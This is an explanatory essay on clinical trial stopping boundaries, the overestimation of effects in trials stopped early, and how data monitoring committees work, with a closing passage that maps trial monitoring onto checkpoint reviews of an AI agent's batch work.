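*The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* traces the revision to a French trial in 2016, in which a healthy volunteer died. The drug had not been tested in people before, although others of its type had. The first volunteer fell ill only after five daily doses, so a gap of a few hours at the start would have protected nobody. Staff gave the rest of the group another dose the morning after he went into hospital. A waiting period helps only if it is longer than the delay before harm appears and news of the first case reaches the person giving the next dose.

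Sentinel dosing adds only about a day to a trial that could otherwise dose its whole group in an hour. But one person is likely to reveal only a common reaction. TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, whereas a drug that harmed one person in six would leave the sentinel unhurt five times out of six. In the billing migration, the manager could move one batch of accounts with early billing dates and wait for its invoices before allowing the rest. That batch would expose a fault that affects every account, but could easily miss one that affects only a rare price plan.

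### Two identical trials with different results

Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid protein from the brain, in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Each had about 1,640 patients with early Alzheimer's disease, who received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. The main outcome was the change on an 18-point dementia scale. The plan included one futility look, after about half the patients had had time to finish. Biogen would stop if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. It calculated conditional power by predicting the remaining results from the combined trend in the two trials.

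The data up to 26 December 2018 met that rule, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019. Patients had kept attending visits during those three months, so the company had more data to analyse. In October 2019 it announced that the high dose had worked in EMERGE. In the final figures, high-dose patients in that trial declined 22% less than the placebo group, a difference of 0.39 points with a p-value of about 0.01. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients did 0.03 points worse than the placebo group.

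Biogen's explanation was that the patients in the futility analysis had received too little of the drug. At first, patients with a gene variant that makes brain swelling more likely on the drug could not receive the full high dose. A 2017 protocol change allowed it, so patients who joined later tended to get more. If that is right, results from the first half of the patients did not reliably predict results from the second half, and combining the trials hid the difference between them.

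The other explanation is chance. The average difference between high-dose and placebo patients across the two trials is only about 0.18 points, and Biogen chose its explanation after seeing the results. A 20% limit under the observed trend stops some trials of an effective drug that would have succeeded, as in the worked example of futility rules. One reversal is therefore not surprising and does not prove that aducanumab works.

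The early stop made the question much harder to settle. Almost none of the FDA's outside advisers found EMERGE convincing in November 2020. The agency approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm a benefit. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was dropping the drug and ending that trial.

### A vaccine trial that dropped its first look

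The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine began in July 2020 and eventually had about 44,000 participants. It counted cases of Covid-19 that began at least seven days after the second dose, and the plan had four interim looks before a final analysis at 164 cases. The Bayesian rule required, at each interim look, a posterior probability above 99.5% that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases. With arms of equal size, this sets a maximum number of cases among vaccinated people.

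| Cases in both arms | Most cases allowed in the vaccine arm | Share of cases prevented at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 77% |
| 62 | 15 | 68% |
| 92 | 25 | 63% |
| 120 | 35 | 59% |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52% |

Many scientists thought 32 cases were too few to support a vaccine for hundreds of millions of people. In late October the companies decided to drop the 32-case analysis and discussed the change with the FDA. During the discussions they left swabs from participants with symptoms in storage and stopped confirming cases. When the laboratory caught up, there were 94 cases. The committee analysed them on 8 November, and the next day the companies announced that the vaccine prevented more than 90% of cases. That means at most 8 of the 94 cases were in the vaccine arm, where the limit was about 25. The final analysis had 8 cases in the vaccine arm and 162 in the placebo arm.

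Dropping a look cannot raise the false positive rate if the other limits stay the same. It matters that the people who changed the schedule did not know which participants with Covid-19 had received the vaccine. If they had seen a disappointing split at 30 cases and then decided to wait for 62, they would have been avoiding bad news.

The change delayed the answer. With a vaccine that prevents 95% of cases, an average of one or two of the first 32 cases would have been in vaccinated people, so the result would almost certainly have crossed the limit. The announcement came six days after the American presidential election, and President Trump claimed that the timing was political. But an earlier result would probably not have made the vaccine available much sooner, because the FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their second dose, and the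 trial reached that point only later in November. The agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

The companies then began offering the vaccine to the placebo group, which gradually ended the comparison. Their later analysis showed that protection fell from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months. An analysis in November could not have detected that decline because not enough time had passed.

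### Learning from a handful of cases

Most of the failures in these trials came from an assumption outside the formula. CAST's limit was correct for the events in its database, but ten events were missing from it. The WHI test depended on an assumption about how quickly hormones act, and the futility rule for aducanumab assumed that later patients would resemble earlier ones. These assumptions went into the plans before anyone had the data to check them. A reviewer can look for such assumptions in a plan, and the WHI committee showed that a trial can add a second analysis without discarding the first.

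Judgement sometimes favoured continuing past a limit and sometimes favoured stopping before one was reached. CAST's committee did not stop the trial when the figures were beyond the limit, which was reasonable given how incomplete they were. The NHLBI ended the oestrogen-alone trial when no disease had crossed its limit, and BHAT came within a few votes of continuing after a crossing. It is hard to say which of these decisions were right, since nobody can know what would have happened under the other choice. The published accounts of BHAT, CAST and the WHI also come from people who worked on those trials and may be inclined to see the decisions as sensible.

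Six chosen cases can't show how often any of this happens. Committees also meet for trials in which nothing crosses a limit, and few people write book chapters about them. The same six cases could be found whether boundaries lead to a bad decision in one trial out of a hundred or one out of five. That difference matters to anyone choosing a rule, and measuring it would take a count across many trials, including those in which nothing crossed a limit.

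## Comparisons of trials stopped early with trials that ran to the end

Researchers agree that trials stopped early for benefit overstate that benefit, but they have argued for about twenty years over how much and whether it matters. The size of the overstatement is a narrower question than how often stopping boundaries lead to bad decisions, but it is easier to measure.

### Why a stopped trial tends to overstate the effect

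Suppose the committee of the 1,040-patient trial used earlier to illustrate futility rules looks at the data once, halfway through, and stops for benefit if the z-score reaches the O'Brien-Fleming-type limit of 2.96. In that trial, 40% of patients recover on standard care. With 260 patients per arm at the halfway point, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the trial stops only if the new treatment is ahead by about 13 points or more. If the true gain is 10 points, every trial that stops early overstates it, while trials with smaller observed gains at that point continue. The table gives averages calculated from the normal distribution.

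| True gain | Chance of stopping halfway | Average gain shown by stopped trials | Average gain shown by completed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.15% | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 points | 3.5% | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 points | 25% | 15.5 | 9.1 |
| 15 points | 68% | 17.3 | 12.6 |

Trials that stop early exaggerate a drug's benefit most when stopping was least likely. Few trials of a drug with a true gain of 5 points stop halfway, but those that do show nearly three times that gain. *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)* (Walter, Guyatt and colleagues, 2019) derives general formulas that lead to the same conclusion. Statisticians use the term conditional bias for the average error among trials that stopped at a particular look.

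Stopping for futility has the opposite effect. Under the trend rule described earlier, 9% of trials of a drug with a 10-point gain stop halfway, and those trials show an average gain of about 2 points. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, published in 2020, found 52 real trials that had stopped for futility. Most had no stopping rule set in advance, and few reported a low conditional power to justify stopping.

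The manager of the billing migration would meet the same problem. Suppose 3% of the converted accounts contain an error, scattered at random, and she stops the run when any batch of 100 has seven or more errors. Over 20 batches, she has nearly a 50% chance of stopping. The batch that triggers the stop will contain about 7.5 errors on average. If she estimated the total from that batch alone, she would get about 150 faulty accounts out of 2,000, when the real number is 60. She would get a better estimate by using all the batches so far.

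### Surveys of real trials

Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, searched the medical literature up to November 2004 and found 143 trials that had stopped early because the new treatment seemed to work. Five leading journals had published 92 of them. Among trials that gave a planned size and had stopped recruiting, the average enrolment was 63% of the plan. The median trial had recorded only 66 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The median risk ratio (the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group) was 0.53, so the typical treatment appeared to cut the risk almost in half.

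Effects were much larger in trials with few events. Trials with fewer events than the median had 28 times the odds of an effect larger than the median. No trial with more than 195 events had a risk ratio below 0.50.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With arms of equal size, reaching a z-score of about 3 with 66 events takes a split of roughly 45 to 21 between the arms, a risk ratio of 0.47. With 500 events, a split of 284 to 216 is enough, a risk ratio of 0.76. A small trial can't cross a strict boundary without showing a huge effect, so it's impossible to tell from the survey alone whether the effects were exaggerated or real.

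In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared trials stopped early with completed trials on the same questions. They found the completed trials through systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on one question. Reviewers who could not see the results judged which trials were similar enough to compare. The final set had 91 stopped trials and 424 completed ones on 63 questions.

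Across the 63 questions, the risk ratio in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times the risk ratio in the completed ones (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk (a risk ratio of 0.8), stopped trials would typically show a 43% reduction (0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57). In 39 of the questions, the completed trials taken together did not show a statistically significant benefit.

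The size of the gap depended on the number of events in the stopped trials.

| Events in the stopped trial | Average ratio | What a true 20% reduction would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 70% |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 48% |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 30% |

Of the 91 stopped trials, 69 had a stopping rule set in advance, but having one made no clear difference to the estimated effect once the analysis accounted for the number of events. The theory predicts this, because a boundary limits how often a useless treatment crosses it but does not correct the estimate afterwards. Bassler and colleagues recommended rules that require a large number of events before a trial can stop.

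### The objection to the comparison

*JAMA*, which had published the study, printed four critical letters in July 2010 under the title *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. The statisticians Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor compared the study's method to putting patients who had recovered in the treatment group and those who had not in the control group. Trials were in the stopped group because their results were good, so that group was guaranteed to have better results. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes called the difference "both predictable and uninformative". They argued that bias is a property of a procedure across all the trials that use it, and that the estimates from those trials are nearly correct on average.

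The table of calculated gains supports them on the average gain. When the true gain is 10 points, the quarter of trials that stop early, at 520 patients, report an average of 15.5 points, and the rest report an average of 9.1 points from 1,040 patients. The average weighted by number of patients is 10.0 if a reviewer includes all the trials and 9.1 if the reviewer leaves out the stopped ones. Schou and Marschner (2013), in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*, found the same pattern in simulations of meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Including every trial gave essentially unbiased estimates, while excluding the stopped ones gave estimates that were too low and appeared more precise than they were.

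Completed trials that could have been stopped early are therefore a selected group too. Schou and Marschner estimated that an adequately powered trial that continues after a single interim analysis at its halfway point underestimates the effect by about 10% to 20%. But this underestimation probably explains little of the gap that Bassler and colleagues found, because only 55 of their 424 completed trials reported a planned stopping rule.

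Freidlin and Korn (2009), in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, argued that a fair comparison for trials stopped early is with successful trials of a fixed size, which also tend to exaggerate the treatment's effect because good luck makes success more likely. They simulated stopped trials and compared them with a similar set of successful fixed-size trials. They concluded that stopping once a trial has at least half of its planned information has a negligible effect on the estimate, provided that the trial is large enough and has a well-designed plan.

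In the example, about a quarter of trials of the 10-point drug stop halfway, and these show an average effect of 15.5 points. If nobody had looked early, the most successful quarter of the same trials would have ended with an average of about 13.9. So most of the 5.5-point exaggeration comes from singling out the best results, and stopping early adds the other 1.6 points. A doctor who reads about one of the stopped trials will still be misled by the full 5.5 points on average.

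Some of the critics also questioned the matching. Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, examined trials of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug. The stopped trials had tested it after surgery, whereas two of the three completed trials had tested it in cancer that had already spread. The one completed trial in the same setting showed an effect at least as large as the stopped trials did. In an earlier review of their institute's cancer trials, *Stopping or Reporting Early for Positive Results in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2009), the three seldom found a substantial change between the results at stopping and those after longer follow-up. Longer follow-up of the same patients is a weak check, though, because the lucky early results remain in the data.

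### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori replied that the ideal comparison would be with fixed-size trials that had no option to stop, but that these are rare and hard to identify. They had also compared the stopped trials with all trials on each question, including the stopped ones, as Goodman had once recommended. That comparison gave a ratio of 0.85, still a substantial exaggeration. In their main comparison, the ratio for cancer and blood disorders alone was 0.75, so cancer trials did not seem to be an exception.

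They also thought the simulations were too idealized, because trials stopped early had more weight in real meta-analyses than theory predicts. One possible reason is that journals publish successes more readily than failures. Another is a freezing effect, in which a celebrated early success discourages further trials, leaving no later results to average with its inflated estimate.

The two sides have since moved closer on the theory. A later paper from Bassler's group, *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, accepts that pooling trials with proper stopping rules should overestimate the effect only trivially, but repeats the warnings about publication and freezing. The 2019 formulas, which Guyatt and Bassler helped to derive, put the overall bias at usually less than 10% of the true benefit. Walter and colleagues still warn that results can be quite misleading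 in the trials that actually stop. Scott Berry hasn't dropped the argument either, and criticises the 2010 study at length with Kert Viele in an episode of the podcast *In the Interim...*

Current advice for reviewing several trials together favours including them all, even those stopped early. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, recommends checking whether the result changes without the stopped trials. In *Treatment effect estimates for nontruncated trials need adjustment when conducting sensitivity analyses*, Schou, Marschner and Askie simulated this check on collections of 4, 12 and 24 trials. Leaving out the stopped trials made the treatment look worse than it was, unless the estimates from the completed trials were also adjusted. Including every trial gave the least variable estimates.

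### Correcting the estimate

A trial's report can give an estimate that allows for the early stop. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming wrote in their letter that methods for this already existed and that trialists used them too rarely. Of the 143 trials in the 2005 survey, 129 gave no adjusted result. Montori and colleagues describe two corrections:

- **Insulin in intensive care.** The raw risk ratio for death was 0.58. After adjustment for four interim looks it was 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.98.
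- **Longer treatment with warfarin, a blood thinner, after hip replacement.** One of 184 patients on longer treatment had a clot-related complication, compared with 9 of 176 on shorter treatment. The trial had stopped at a third of its planned size. Adjustment changed the risk ratio from 0.11 to 0.29 and the p-value from 0.03 to 0.24, so the result was no longer significant.

Adjusting for early stopping can't correct every problem with a trial. The insulin trial took place in one hospital, and in 2009 the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial found more deaths under tight glucose control than under conventional control.

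The methods also differ in which bias they correct. One common method estimates the true effect that would give the trial a 50% chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one, counting any earlier stop as a stronger result. If a trial stops at its first look, this method returns the raw estimate unchanged, because no earlier stop was possible. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) quotes a complaint that most adjustments focus on the average over all trials and have little effect on the bias in trials that have stopped.

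Conditional estimates target that bias directly. Analysts can find one by looking up the observed gain among the calculated averages for stopped trials and taking the true gain that produces it. If a trial stops halfway with a gain of 15.5 points, the corrected estimate is 10, because stopped trials average 15.5 when the true gain is 10. An observed gain of 14.6 is corrected to 5. But a trial that barely crosses the limit, with a gain of 13.5 points, gets an estimate below zero, because even with a useless drug, the few trials that stop average 13.9. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026) notes the drawback that the corrected estimate may show no benefit although the trial stopped because of one. Committees may find that hard to explain to patients.

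Another option is shrinkage, which pulls an extreme result towards the effects that similar treatments usually have. Goodman and his co-authors preferred it for single trials. Someone has to judge which treatments are similar, and people who hoped for a large effect may judge differently from people who didn't.

### Whether a drug works and how well

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of drugs whose true effects varied at random, assuming that only 1% of the drugs were as effective as warfarin. The same approach works on a small scale with the 1,040-patient trial. Suppose half the drugs tested do nothing, 40% add 5 percentage points to the recovery rate and 10% add 10. About 4% of the trials stop halfway, and 98% of those are testing a drug that works. The average observed gain in the stopped trials is 15 points,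 but the average true gain of their drugs is 8.

Crossing a stopping boundary is therefore a good reason to end the trial, but it is poor evidence of how much the drug helps. How good a reason it is depends on the mix of drugs being tested. If 90% of them do nothing, 8% add 5 points and 2% add 10, then 15% of the stopped trials are testing a useless drug.

How much the error matters depends on how doctors will use the estimate. Ellenberg and her co-authors argued that when a treatment clearly saves lives, it would be wrong to keep assigning patients to the inferior arm to get a somewhat more precise estimate. Guyatt and his colleagues were most worried about treatments with serious harms, high costs or good alternatives. Suppose the drug in the example causes a side effect in 10% of patients, and patients consider it as bad as not recovering. The drug would be worth taking if it raised the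 recovery rate by 15 percentage points, but not if it raised it by 8.

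## Who sees interim results and who decides

When a trial crosses a stopping boundary, someone still has to see the result, judge whether to trust it and tell the people running the trial. In early randomised trials, the people running the trial often reviewed the results themselves. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) reports that the investigators, the funder or a steering committee reviewed the data without agreed numerical criteria, and that the results were often widely known.

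In 1967 a group led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg advised the American government's heart institute on how to run trials across many hospitals. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2015) traces the independent data monitoring committee to the Greenberg report. Such a committee would monitor the conduct and safety of one trial, which might end early if benefit or harm was clear or the trial was no longer viable.

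The Coronary Drug Project, which tested cholesterol-lowering drugs in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack, was among the first trials to have such a committee. Early on, the z-score for deaths on one drug, clofibrate, passed 1.96 in the drug's favour more than once. The committee let the comparison continue, and by the end 25.5% of the clofibrate group and 25.4% of the placebo group had died. The committee stopped other treatments early, including a high dose of oestrogen that was causing harm.

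### Members, meetings and the reporting statistician

A data monitoring committee usually has three to eight members, including at least one statistician and one clinician, according to *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005), the report of the British DAMOCLES project. Some committees add an ethicist or a patient. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, normally chooses and pays the members. AI companies likewise choose and pay many of their outside evaluators.

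Sponsors usually keep their own staff and the trial's investigators off the committee. It is harder to decide whether to exclude someone who owns a few shares or works on another trial of the same drug, and the people who know most about a disease tend to have the most connections of this kind. Ellenberg gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew because it damaged the heart. The chair of the committee for one important Vioxx trial turned out to have significant financial ties to the manufacturer. Nobody can prove whether the ties affected his judgement, but they made his judgement harder to trust.

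The committee works from a charter that lists its duties, the data it will see, its statistical limits and how it reaches decisions. Most committees aim for consensus, and some vote if they can't reach it. The DAMOCLES Study Group (2005) published a template, *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees*, that others have since used to judge real charters.

Meetings usually have an open and a closed session. In the open session, investigators and the sponsor can discuss recruitment, missing data and other matters that don't reveal which arm is doing better. They then leave, and the committee examines the results by arm with the statistician who prepared them. Some committees see the arms only under labels such as A and B. CAST's committee at first saw them as X and Y. One committee member told CTTI's researchers that this leaves experts speculating about which arm is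 which when they should be evaluating the data. Grant and colleagues also concluded that the disadvantages of hiding the arms' identities seem to outweigh the advantages.

The reporting statistician knows the results between meetings, which is a problem if that person also helps to run the trial. Ellenberg imagines a heart failure trial whose organisers hear that a similar drug has reduced deaths and consider making survival their main outcome. If their statistician already knows that survival in their own trial favours the drug, critics can ask whether the statistician would have discouraged the change if the results had been unfavourable. Most company trials therefore use one statistician for the design and another for the interim analyses, though the second may know the trial less well and explain it less clearly to the committee. Alternatively, the original statistician can prepare the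 interim reports, and a statistician who hasn't seen them can take over if the organisers want to change the design.

### Why the committee recommends and the sponsor decides

*Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 charters, all of which made the committee an advisory body. The usual argument for this is that the trial's organisers are responsible for its conduct. They answer to regulators and must look after the participants when treatment ends, while the committee may meet only twice a year. Grant and colleagues found that most, but not all, people in the field accept this argument.

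A sponsor may need to know the reasons for a data monitoring committee's recommendation before deciding whether to accept it, but the people running the trial shouldn't see the interim results. Mütze and Friede (2020), in *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19*, describe a common solution in which the committee reports to a few senior employees of the sponsor who have no part in running the trial. They can discuss the recommendation without informing the trial team. This matters most when the committee recommends dropping a dose or a group of patients, because the sponsor's marketing plans may depend on that dose or group.

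A sponsor can also influence the recommendation itself. In the Women's Health Initiative, staff of the sponsor, the NHLBI, saw the interim data and joined the monitoring sessions. Ellenberg reports that the institute would not let the committee discuss its recommendations without NHLBI staff present and at times pressed it towards a particular recommendation. According to a 2009 paper on the NHLBI's procedures, when the institute disliked a recommendation, it worked with the committee to revise it into one the institute would accept. Many of the outside experts also depended on government grants. The institute later changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff. BHAT and CAST were also NHLBI trials, so their committees' agreement with the institute is weaker evidence that the two judged separately than it appears.

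Regulators sometimes overrule a trial's data monitoring committee. In ATMOSPHERE, a trial of the drug aliskiren in heart failure, the committee had seen the trial's own results and recommended continuing. European regulators still required the patients with diabetes to stop taking aliskiren, after another trial raised safety concerns about the drug in people with diabetes.

### Why interim results stay confidential

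If investigators learn that the new treatment is doing better, they may stop randomizing patients equally between the arms, and patients in the other arm may leave. If it is doing worse, recruitment may stop before anyone knows whether the difference is real. The sponsor may want to change the design, raise money or start marketing. An interim estimate may be far from the final one, and acting on it can prevent the trial from producing a better one.

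Even a summary can reveal the results. Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane (2017), in *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, began their review because of a heart trial whose sponsor asked for the conditional power before approving more money. The committee refused, on the grounds that the figure would unmask the interim results. The 1,040-patient trial used to illustrate futility rules shows how. Suppose its sponsor learns only that conditional power at the halfway look is 59% if the treatment works as planned. The sponsor knows every other number in the formula:

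(B + 1.621 − 1.96) / 0.707 = 0.23, so B ≈ 0.50

Here 0.23 is the z-score for 59%. Dividing B by √0.5 gives a z-score of about 0.7, which means the new treatment is ahead by about 3 percentage points.

The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when interim results become public. It tested naltrexone-bupropion, a weight-loss drug sold as Contrave, in about 8,900 overweight people at higher risk of heart disease. The FDA wanted evidence that the drug did not greatly increase the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, so the plan included an interim analysis after a quarter of the 378 expected events, meant only to rule out a doubling of the risk. The drug reached the American market in September 2014 partly because of that analysis. In March 2015 the manufacturer, Orexigen, published the interim figures in a filing to investors, after obtaining a patent based on them.

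| Events in LIGHT | Drug | Placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 94 | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Next 98 | 55 | 43 | – |
| First 192 together | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |
| All 243 when the trial ended | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

The first result looked like a 41% reduction in risk. Its z-score was about 2.5, but an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary for benefit would have been above 4 at that point. Over the next 98 events, the drug did worse than the placebo. In May 2015 the trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and the company agreed.

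The early benefit came from only 94 events, so it was always likely to change, and publishing the results did not make it disappear. Publication did help end the trial at 64% of the planned events, when the data were compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The FDA required a new trial to answer the question, and that trial also ended early.

Few people defend what Orexigen did, but people disagree more about complete secrecy. Of the 162 documents that Borg Debono and colleagues reviewed, 71 opposed any sharing of interim results, 73 opposed it with exceptions, and 18 were in favour. Only six of the documents were surveys and most of the rest were opinion, so these counts mainly reflect what trial specialists believe. The most common reason for an exception is safety. If two committees are monitoring trials of the same drug and one sees a worrying pattern, the other would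 want to know. Only one of the 13 charters, for a large Covid-19 trial, explicitly allowed committees to share results in this way.

### A committee that objected to its sponsor's figures

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had prevented 79% of symptomatic cases in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The trial's data monitoring committee had seen later data. Within hours it wrote to the company and to the government bodies supporting the trial, putting the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74% and calling the company's figures outdated and potentially misleading. Early the next morning one of those bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the committee's concern public.

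The company replied that it had used the cut-off date in its plan. On 25 March it published an analysis of 190 cases with an efficacy of 76%, and the final published figure was 74%. The vaccine clearly worked by any of these figures, but the committee objected that the company had announced a favourable older figure when it could have used a more complete one. The plan didn't prevent this because it specified the analysis but not what the company should say if newer data looked worse.

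The dispute became public because the committee could write to someone other than the company. One charter that Eckstein and colleagues studied, for a publicly funded British trial of a dengue treatment, bars committee members from announcing their recommendation or the sponsor's decision. If the committee and the sponsor can't agree, the committee may disband. Disbanding without explanation would protect the confidentiality of the data, but it wouldn't tell participants much.

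### What surveys and audits have found

DAMOCLES combined literature reviews, surveys, interviews and case studies of four committees. Grant and colleagues requested information on 40 ongoing trials, mostly publicly funded and British, and received it for 36. CTTI surveyed 76 committee members, 52 people who organise committees and 15 representatives of statistical centres in late 2014, then held focus groups with 42 people. The table shows some findings from these studies alongside the audit of charters.

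| Question | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial have a committee? | 20 of 36 | Grant and colleagues |
| Was there a formal policy on members' conflicts of interest? | 1 of 20 | Grant and colleagues |
| Did the trial's own statistician prepare the interim analysis? | 17 of 18 | Grant and colleagues |
| Had the member had formal training for the role? | 6 of 72 | CTTI |
| Did the charter give the committee unblinded results? | 10 of 13 | Eckstein and colleagues |
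| Did the charter cover disputes with the sponsor or trial leaders? | 2 of 13 | Eckstein and colleagues |

In two of the 20 trials with a committee in the DAMOCLES survey, the members were not independent of the trial. One was a drug company's trial, and its committee members were company employees who did not work on it directly. Training may not have improved much since CTTI's survey. Only one of the 22 members interviewed for *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* had been trained specifically for the work, and most had learned by doing it.

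The samples probably make the system look better than it is. Several drug companies refused to give the DAMOCLES researchers information, or promised it and never sent it. CTTI's invitation could be forwarded to anyone, so nobody knows how many people ignored it. Eckstein and colleagues asked the investigators of 18 Covid-19 trials for their charters and received four. Three of the five commercial charters in their sample came from documents disclosed in lawsuits.

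CTTI presented a comparison of published trials in which the share that reported having a committee rose from 18% in 2000 to 39% in 2010. Among registered mid-stage and late-stage trials from 2007 to 2013, 21% of those with a committee ended early, compared with 12% of those without. Sponsors tend to appoint committees for longer and riskier trials, so this difference doesn't show that committees cause trials to stop early.

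The surveys provide little evidence of how often anyone overrules a rule or a recommendation. The members CTTI surveyed said that sponsors accepted their recommendations and that any pressure came from fellow members. Mütze and Friede also say that sponsors usually, but not always, follow recommendations. Neither source gives a count, and members who felt pressure may be reluctant to report it. There seems to be no figure for how often committees continue after a trial crosses a boundary. Part of the reason is that the important discussions happen in closed sessions, which researchers seldom get to study, as Snowdon, Elbourne and colleagues (2015) point out in *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*.

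Experiments on committees' decisions are also hard to find. The DAMOCLES team had to rely on general psychological research on small groups, and listed voting and formal decision tools among the subjects that still needed study. From that research and their interviews, they concluded that errors are less likely when every member takes part, disagreements are talked through and the committee works systematically through its options. In something close to an experiment, the Women's Health Initiative's statisticians gave committee members invented results and asked whether they would stop the trial, but this was a rehearsal for one trial and didn't compare ways of deciding.

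### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's March 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees recommended, among other things, that a statistician separate from the trial team prepare the interim reports. In February 2024 the FDA published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). At the end of July 2026 the agency still described the draft on its website as neither final nor in effect, so the 2006 version remained in place.

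American rules require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. For other trials, the FDA's draft guidance asks sponsors to consider whether a committee could make a practical difference. The agency says a committee may be "impractical and of little value" in a trial with quick enrolment and short follow-up (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*). If a sponsor wants one anyway, the FDA recommends planning ways for it to act in time, such as pausing before each dose increase. Some of the regulators and ethics reviewers in CTTI's focus groups said that sponsors overuse committees and that committees meet too rarely to catch a serious safety event as it happens.

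The draft also treats strong opinions about a treatment's merits as a possible conflict of interest. Someone who holds them may be unable to review the data objectively, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's summary, *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). A committee that recommends a change should give the sponsor only the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide. The committee should also keep minutes, which the FDA may ask to see.

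### Whether boundaries are rules or guidelines

According to Ellenberg, it is well accepted that committees treat stopping boundaries as guidelines. A committee can continue a trial past a boundary for benefit, or stop it for harm before reaching a boundary, without raising the risk of a false claim of benefit. But if it could announce a benefit whenever the evidence seemed good enough, repeated looks at the data would raise that risk, which boundaries were invented to control.

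Committees can use more sensitive alarms for harm if they have discretion over whether to stop the trial. Mütze and Friede simulated Covid-19 trials of 500 or 1,000 patients with weekly tests for excess harm. With a one-sided threshold of 2.5%, about 10% of trials of a harmless drug triggered an alarm at least once, and with 5% about 20% did. Organisers can accept that many false alarms when an alarm only obliges the committee to look at all the data. If every alarm ended the trial, they would need a stricter threshold and would detect real harm later.

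A committee's discretion to continue past a stopping limit can also harm patients. Suppose the committee of the 1,040-patient trial sees a limit for benefit crossed halfway and continues to the end to be sure. If the true gain is 10 percentage points, the second half puts 260 more people on standard care, and about 26 fewer of them will recover than would have on the new treatment. Continuing also lowers the average estimate in such trials from 15.5 points to about 12.8, which removes about half of the exaggeration. A committee might reasonably stop or continue, but it should choose before it sees which treatment is doing better.

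Ellenberg similarly argues that a committee should commit to the agreed criteria unless something, such as an unexpected side effect, calls the balance of benefit and risk into question. Some people have suggested that members could also ignore a crossed boundary if they doubt the effect is as large as it looks. Ellenberg replies that they should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start. Doubts about large early effects are predictable, so a committee can account for them when it sets the boundary.

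DeMets (2013), in *Data monitoring committees*, complains that charters have grown longer and more like contracts that members must follow to the letter, which experience shows is often impossible. CTTI's participants wanted charters to leave room for judgement, but also warned that committees need discipline when deciding under pressure. But ten of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined contained numerical boundaries with no principles for applying them. Two explained that the limits reflected how much evidence it would take to change medical practice, which gives members something to reason from when a case doesn't fit.

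Many departures from the plan could be written into it in advance. Late reports like those in CAST are normal in trials, so a charter could require staff to collect all outstanding reports within two weeks of a harm limit being crossed, and the committee to meet again after that. In CAST, seven months passed between the first crossing and the recommendation to stop.

The manager of the billing migration could do the same. If she has decided to stop the run when a batch has seven or more errors, and a batch has eight that are all one-penny rounding differences, continuing is sensible. But she could have excluded rounding differences from the count before the run began. If she excludes them only after the limit is reached, with the project already late, no one, including her, can be sure that she is continuing because the errors are harmless rather than because of the delay.

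## Which parts of the trial model fit an AI agent's run

A manager can calculate error rates for an agent's run much as a statistician does for a trial, but the results depend on assumptions that statisticians made with patients in mind. The table matches trial terms to their counterparts in an agent's run. These matches are inferences from how trials and agents work, and no experiment has established them.

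| In a trial | In an agent's run | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Item of work, such as one customer account | Well, if the items are similar |
| Patient's outcome | Verdict on a reviewed item | Loosely, because a record can look right and still produce a wrong bill |
| Control arm | Tolerated error rate, such as 1% | Poorly |
| Interim look | Review at a checkpoint | Well |
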